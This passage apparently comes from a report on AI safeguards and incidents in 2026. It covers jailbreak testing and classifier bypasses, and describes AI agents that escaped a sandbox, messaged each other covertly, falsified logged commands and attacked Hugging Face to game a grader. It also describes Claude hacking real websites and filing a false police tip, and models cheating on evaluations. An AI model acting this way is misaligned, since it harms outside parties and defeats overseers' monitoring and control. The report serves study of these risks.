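In each of these tests, the attackers had limited time and money. A $15,000 prize will attract a talented student for a few weekends, but an intelligence service could pay a whole team for a year and would have good reason to keep a successful jailbreak secret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives, especially since they could collect the money for answers with only half the full detail.

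Failing to find a jailbreak also puts only a loose limit on how common jailbreaks are. If 500 expert-chosen attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of attacks of that kind would work. But an attacker needs only one success and can try other kinds of attack.

Attackers can also bypass the classifier. During the trial of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an engineering mistake that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test that covered only the classifier would have missed this. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and red teaming through the normal interface cannot measure how likely such a theft is.

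Other features of the tests make the safeguards look worse than they are. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Someone making a real weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged and let people keep trying all week, whereas a company can normally update its classifiers and investigate suspicious accounts. An answer that breaks the rules may also be wrong, and AISI points out that its measure of success doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

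The tests probably understate how well safeguards work against amateurs, who would have no one grading their attempts and might lose their accounts, and overstate how well they work against a patient, well-funded group. Incidents are better evidence than laboratory tests for estimating how often people actually misuse models.

### Safety training and its effect on capability

Safety training needs no separate program to check each answer, so it adds little to the cost of running a model, but it is much weaker than classifiers against skilled attackers. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts from their red-teaming trial against several versions of Claude. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and about 14% on one with it. Adding a classifier for requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding another for answers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even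 without safeguards because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers, and so got harmless answers.

Safety training could still make models less capable. If it did, the models that resist attacks best might be worse at other things. In 2025, AISI compared models' results in a public attack competition with their scores on a science exam. The exam scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

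This is evidence against a large trade-off between safety and capability, but it isn't decisive. A rich company can afford both better research and better safeguards, and the better research would hide some of the capability lost to the safeguards. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

Training also has to prevent harm that nobody requests, which a classifier for weapons questions does little to stop. One measurable example is cheating, where a model breaks a task's rules to complete it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, this included searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated computer systems. When users challenged the models, they called the behavior wrong less than half the time.

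More capable models were no more likely to cheat in AISI's tests, and the researchers suspect that training methods cause the cheating. If they are right, a company can reduce cheating by changing how it trains its models, without waiting for more capable models or using less capable ones. Even if the rate of cheating stays the same, the problem could still grow because people give newer models more tasks and more access.

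Even a low rate of cheating adds up when a company uses agents heavily. A model that cheated 1% of the time would cheat about ten times in 1,000 runs. This arithmetic is more realistic here than it was for jailbreaks, because nobody has to find a clever prompt and no account gets banned.

A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessors. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install.

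### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards don't work on open-weight models, which Davies estimates are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write the hundreds of dangerous requests they needed to test the frontier models. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed ones often refused.

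Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that stays with the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, tested whether removing text about dangerous biology would keep a model from learning it. The researchers used a keyword list and a classifier to find high-risk documents, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. They removed about 8 to 9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025), and the resulting models did as well on standard tasks as models trained on unfiltered data.

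Filtering caused almost no measured loss of general ability. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the study by one of the groups behind it, reports that the filters also removed a significant amount of harmless text. A more accurate filter should be able to remove much less harmless text. Unlike a classifier, a filter adds no computation when somebody uses the model. But the developer has to choose it before training begins and can't cheaply correct a mistake afterward.

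The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of expert-selected papers about biological risks. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The protection from filtering lasted much longer, consistent with the roughly tenfold advantage that Bengio and colleagues report.

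Even when filtering training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's memory, the model may be able to use what it finds by searching the web or reading a file. This matters more as models get better at research. Filtering is also better suited to biological threats than to cyberattacks, because a general-purpose model can do without the details of growing dangerous viruses, but a model that knows how to repair security flaws already knows much of what it would need to exploit them.

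The results are less encouraging for models trained on biological sequences than for those trained on ordinary text. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models and largely preserved other abilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive retraining. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* concludes that current filtering may not be particularly effective. In some cases, retraining quickly restored what filtering had removed. One likely reason is that biological sequences resemble one another, so a model can learn something about a virus excluded from its training data from related viruses that were left in.

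Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so their missing safeguards matter. If they were ten years behind, the missing safeguards would hardly affect the most dangerous capabilities.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Skill at cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai | About 6 months |
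| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | September 2026 | Epoch's general index of capabilities | About 4 months on average |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Time taken to match earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

The first estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also found that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data, close to Epoch's figure. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), depends heavily on the model, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed frontier and Ergo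 almost six.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open-weight models as a few months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety. In AISI's cyber tests, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this easily. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

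If a company's classifiers were perfect, they would keep a new capability away from attackers for perhaps three to seven months, until an open-weight model could do the same thing. Defenders can use this period, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Four months is plenty of time for a software company that can write and distribute a patch in two weeks, but probably not enough for a hospital with old equipment.

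## What incidents and misuse in deployed systems show

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, OpenAI models carried out attacks during a test for which the company had switched off some safeguards. Their main target was Hugging Face, which was not involved in running the test. The incident differs from most controlled tests, in which people attack a model's safeguards.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

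In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

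Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and enough budget to run for days tended to end up looking for ways to cheat.

Agents in the sandboxes could download software from a shared service called Artifactory. On July 8, agents used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They also discovered that they could create folders on Artifactory whose names other agents could read, so they began writing messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. One agent handed out hundreds of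 assignments. Others ruined their own chances of finishing a task to learn something useful to the group.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's report gives more weight to another motive, the search for solutions. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score without the attack, using the flags they already had.

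On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials when the server opened it. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several parts. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

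About 700 agents took part. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

Agents targeted other organizations besides Hugging Face. They took over one organization's software on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. They used a leaked password to store material in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a group of its machines.

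### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it hired outside investigators. Neither company's account estimates the financial cost of the damage.

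OpenAI learned of the attack from that announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate. On July 20, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, they realized that their agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had also missed several chances to prevent it. In May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were communicating through Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory and paused its cyber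 tests. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The monitoring tool worked in June, but the people who read the alert made the wrong decision. If they had stopped the test then, OpenAI would have lost some results and perhaps a few weeks while it secured Artifactory properly. That loss matters to a company in a race, but it's small compared with what happened on July 25, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

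The incident is good evidence that loss of control can happen. The agents did something nobody had asked for, and an outside company had to clean up after them. But they escaped from a hacking test with several protections off, and they were trying to get a good score rather than do damage. The incident doesn't show that an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

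OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers to see what the models could do without them. It also hadn't extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to this kind of research. The sandbox was supposed to make up for both gaps, but it failed.

After the attack, OpenAI tested the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

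If these results are right, they support the view that safeguards and fast development are compatible, since OpenAI already had most of the tools. But the findings are OpenAI's own, and it's easier to build a monitor that catches an attack you have already seen. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven of the 700 attackers. Since the agents shared every password and technique they found, a few of them might have been enough to do much of the same damage.

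A developer can't measure a model's full hacking ability with the classifiers on, so the most dangerous tests will often run with the fewest safeguards. The obvious remedy is better sandboxes. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Amodei used the incident to argue more broadly for pacing.

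Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. METR's investigators had the same problem at OpenAI, which gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber classifiers. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Still, the safeguards blocked legitimate work when it was urgent, and providers could avoid this by approving trusted defenders in advance.

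### What METR could check

METR's report of August 26 is unusual because outsiders rarely see a company's raw records after an accident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI.

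Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR caught none of them lying but couldn't rule it out.

The records weren't entirely reliable either. The attacking agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small experiments, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand, so neither explains the difference. It matters because false transcripts can mislead a safeguard that relies on them. As far as METR could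 tell, the agents didn't tamper with their written reasoning, where they were often very frank about what they were doing.

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove nonpublic information from the report. The investigation didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions are much better evidence about how the agents behaved than about how well OpenAI protects the public from those agents.

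### Claude on real websites

Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* on July 31 that Claude had hacked three companies during tests and that two of them hadn't noticed. The cause was more mundane than in OpenAI's case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, someone had misconfigured the tests, so Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access when the connection was live. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

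The cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's products were absent here too. Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a different set of problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on what Claude could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

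The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but not submitting forms.

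Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and took another nine days to tell the police, according to the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An ordinary spam filter on the police website was the safeguard that worked, so no detective saw the tip. If the message had been more convincing or the filter worse, detectives might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness.

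Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of these cases came from what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also blames persistence for part of the Hugging Face attack. This is awkward for both companies because customers pay for persistence, and an agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful. Anthropic says it is changing its training to reduce the misbehavior, but it doesn't say how much less useful this will make Claude.

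Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Its researchers can still test Claude on copies of websites, but they will learn less about how it behaves on real ones. This hampers safety research as well as development, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested.

### People who misuse models

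The best public evidence on deliberate misuse comes from AI companies' threat reports, which describe people the companies have caught. Accidents in testing provide little evidence about such misuse.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone did with AI than they would have without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It thinks many commentators worry too much about AI writing attack code and too little about the help it gives at every other stage of an attack. If so, a classifier that only blocks attack code will miss a lot, because attackers also need to research victims and sort through stolen files, and those requests look much like office work.

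It is hard to measure how much AI helped these criminals because nobody can see what they would have done without it. The cases are still evidence against the claim that safeguards are sufficient, because they misused Claude before Anthropic caught them.

### Harm to individual users

A chatbot can also harm the person using it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

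A court has to decide what caused the death, but on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safety training works better in short exchanges and can weaken over a long conversation. Most tests use short conversations, but the users most at risk may have very long ones.

About five weeks later OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents set hours of use and can notify them if a teenager seems to be in serious distress. It also started working on a way to estimate users' ages so that it could treat minors differently. Some adults will get the teenage version by mistake, and some teenagers will lose privacy they may have good reasons to want, but these measures don't slow the development of new models much. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then, so it's hard to believe that speed alone explains why the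 controls came so late.

### Why past incidents are a weak guide

Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. If a company bans 100 accounts, it may have caught nearly everyone who was misusing its model or only 1% of them. Threat reports rarely include people who gave up after a dangerous request was refused, although those are the safeguard's successes, and they can't include people who got what they wanted unnoticed. Victims may not know they were attacked, as with two of the three companies that Claude hacked. METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log them systematically.

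Most of the reporting also comes from companies with commercial interests, which may understate an incident to protect their reputation or publicize it to show how vigilant they are and how powerful their models are. Anthropic says its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the cases it lists, but Anthropic decided what to look for. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all published accounts that agree on the main events.

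The damage so far has been modest, and people disagree about what to infer from that. Luck was part of the reason it was modest. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on July 12. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face didn't lock out the rest until the next day. Models have also improved since the attack. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the tasks they can do would have grown about two and a half times by early December.

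Defenses have also improved, partly because of these incidents. An accident that leads to better sandboxes makes the same accident less likely, so it would be wrong to predict growing damage just by extrapolating from the damage so far. But small losses in 2026 don't prove that losses will stay small.

### Holding a capability back

Sometimes a company avoids an incident by not releasing a model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. It gave access only to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

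The delay cost Anthropic sales and excluded smaller companies and independent researchers who might have used the model for defense. It also gave the chosen organizations a head start, whose value depended on how many flaws they repaired before comparable models became available. AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyberattacks suggests they had little time. The limited release delayed a product much more than it slowed development, because Anthropic could keep training new models. It is also some evidence against the charge that AI companies' warnings are only marketing, although restricting access to a product can increase demand for it.

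In their December 5 statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld the methods their models had used to find the weaknesses. This gives people who have to replace vulnerable encryption more time before attackers can copy the work. But outside cryptographers can't fully check the findings or help fix the problem, and people who don't know which systems are affected may worry about the wrong ones. A false rumor about RSA spread while the companies were still silent.

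Two companies found these weaknesses separately, so a third may find them too. Secrecy helps only until that happens, and nobody outside the companies can yet say whether that will be long enough.

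## Whether companies have kept their voluntary safety promises

Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos Preview. Many safeguards depend on choices like this one, which companies often promise in advance. These promises are easy to make, so the real test is whether companies keep them when doing so would mean losing time or customers to a rival.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the company will apply if it has. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, rewards for people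 who report jailbreaks, and tighter protection of the model weights.

Testing whether a model has passed a risk threshold is the hardest part to get right. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But a model that passes a written test might still be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

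### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original version as stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

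Anthropic's voluntary promise led to one of the strongest safeguards in use, at a cost the company could easily afford. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy, and it activated the stricter set of protections in May 2025 at what it calls "reasonable costs". The classifiers' computing overhead later fell to about 1%.

Anthropic had some small lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking for several answers and keeping the best one. Testing without them can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't rush them. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter protections, it narrowed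 its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published each change with an explanation, but both made the policy easier to meet.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and, separately, more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A separate roadmap sets targets for safety research, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

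Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND says that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels of safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

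Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some of them now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

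Anthropic had always called the policy a "living document", so it had never promised to keep the wording unchanged. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise before that happened. In the new policy, it acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen". Two weeks before the rewrite, it had also written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

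The race model predicts roughly this, because even a sincere team has a reason to drop precautions that its rivals don't take. So Anthropic's explanation and the critics' claim that such promises are unreliable can both be true.

### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

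Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when people worry most about safety. FAR.AI's summer tests suggest the industry is at least partly in that situation, since Google's and SpaceXAI's models were much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Anthropic can still choose to slow down. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and the same month it limited access to Mythos Preview. It therefore still gave up some sales for safety after dropping its promise, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule for when it must do so.

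### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns recursive self-improvement. A company reaches it when AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have otherwise. Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough to do this, because they may also have to wait for computing power.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speedup from AI was less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the unredacted report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

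The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but the public wording put Anthropic on the safe side of its own threshold, and readers could not see how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

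METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

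On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met it, based on forecasts for future models and the overall pace of its research rather than the performance of its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

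Including forecasts in the threshold makes sense. A benchmark score reflects research already done, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late. Anthropic had admitted this problem on November 2, when it added to the filing that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterward.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Its policy lists what it plans to do at this stage:

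- record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
- run ambitious research projects on security
- test its models systematically for dangerous goals
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined

The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard. Its March 2025 policy had set the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress as a threshold with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic was then still committed not to train or deploy such models without them. That rule might not have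 been triggered by a forecast about future models, but it probably would have applied once a model fulfilled the forecast.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the promises Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter.

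Anthropic's own documents support the charge that it is racing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October version of the filing to mean that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will not slow down on its own.

Anthropic had already given its main answer to this criticism in February, when it argued that a careful company that stops alone leaves frontier development to careless ones. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals and uses its position to make them more careful. It is also convenient, because any company that considers itself the most responsible could use it to justify almost any speed.

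### How the other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute publishes an *AI Safety Index* that gives developers letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and information sharing. They worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
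|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic ranked slightly ahead of the other seven, but the experts thought the whole group was doing badly. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the grades because the company could rank first and still not be good enough.

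These grades are a year old and predate Anthropic's February rewrite. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral about what counts as a good plan, although the outside experts chose the grades. Companies also get credit for publishing documents, because the index relies on them. Google's grade was close to OpenAI's, although Google's model did far worse than OpenAI's in FAR.AI's tests.

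A good framework also doesn't ensure that managers will listen to warnings. OpenAI had one of the two highest grades, but its staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alarm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a later *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

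### The White House Accord

That report came out on September 29, 2026, the day AI executives met President Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Basu lists six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. No Chinese developer signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

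1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

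This structure is sensible, and banks use a similar one. A second team with authority to overrule the on-call staff might have stopped OpenAI's ExploitGym test in June.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to delay a model, so a company could comply fully without slowing down. The auditors report to the board, so the public depends on what the company decides to release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

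### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further on outside assessment than the accord did. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access much like its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the first step of his pacing plan, but they don't slow development by themselves.

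Evaluators previously worked under much weaker terms. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

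| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
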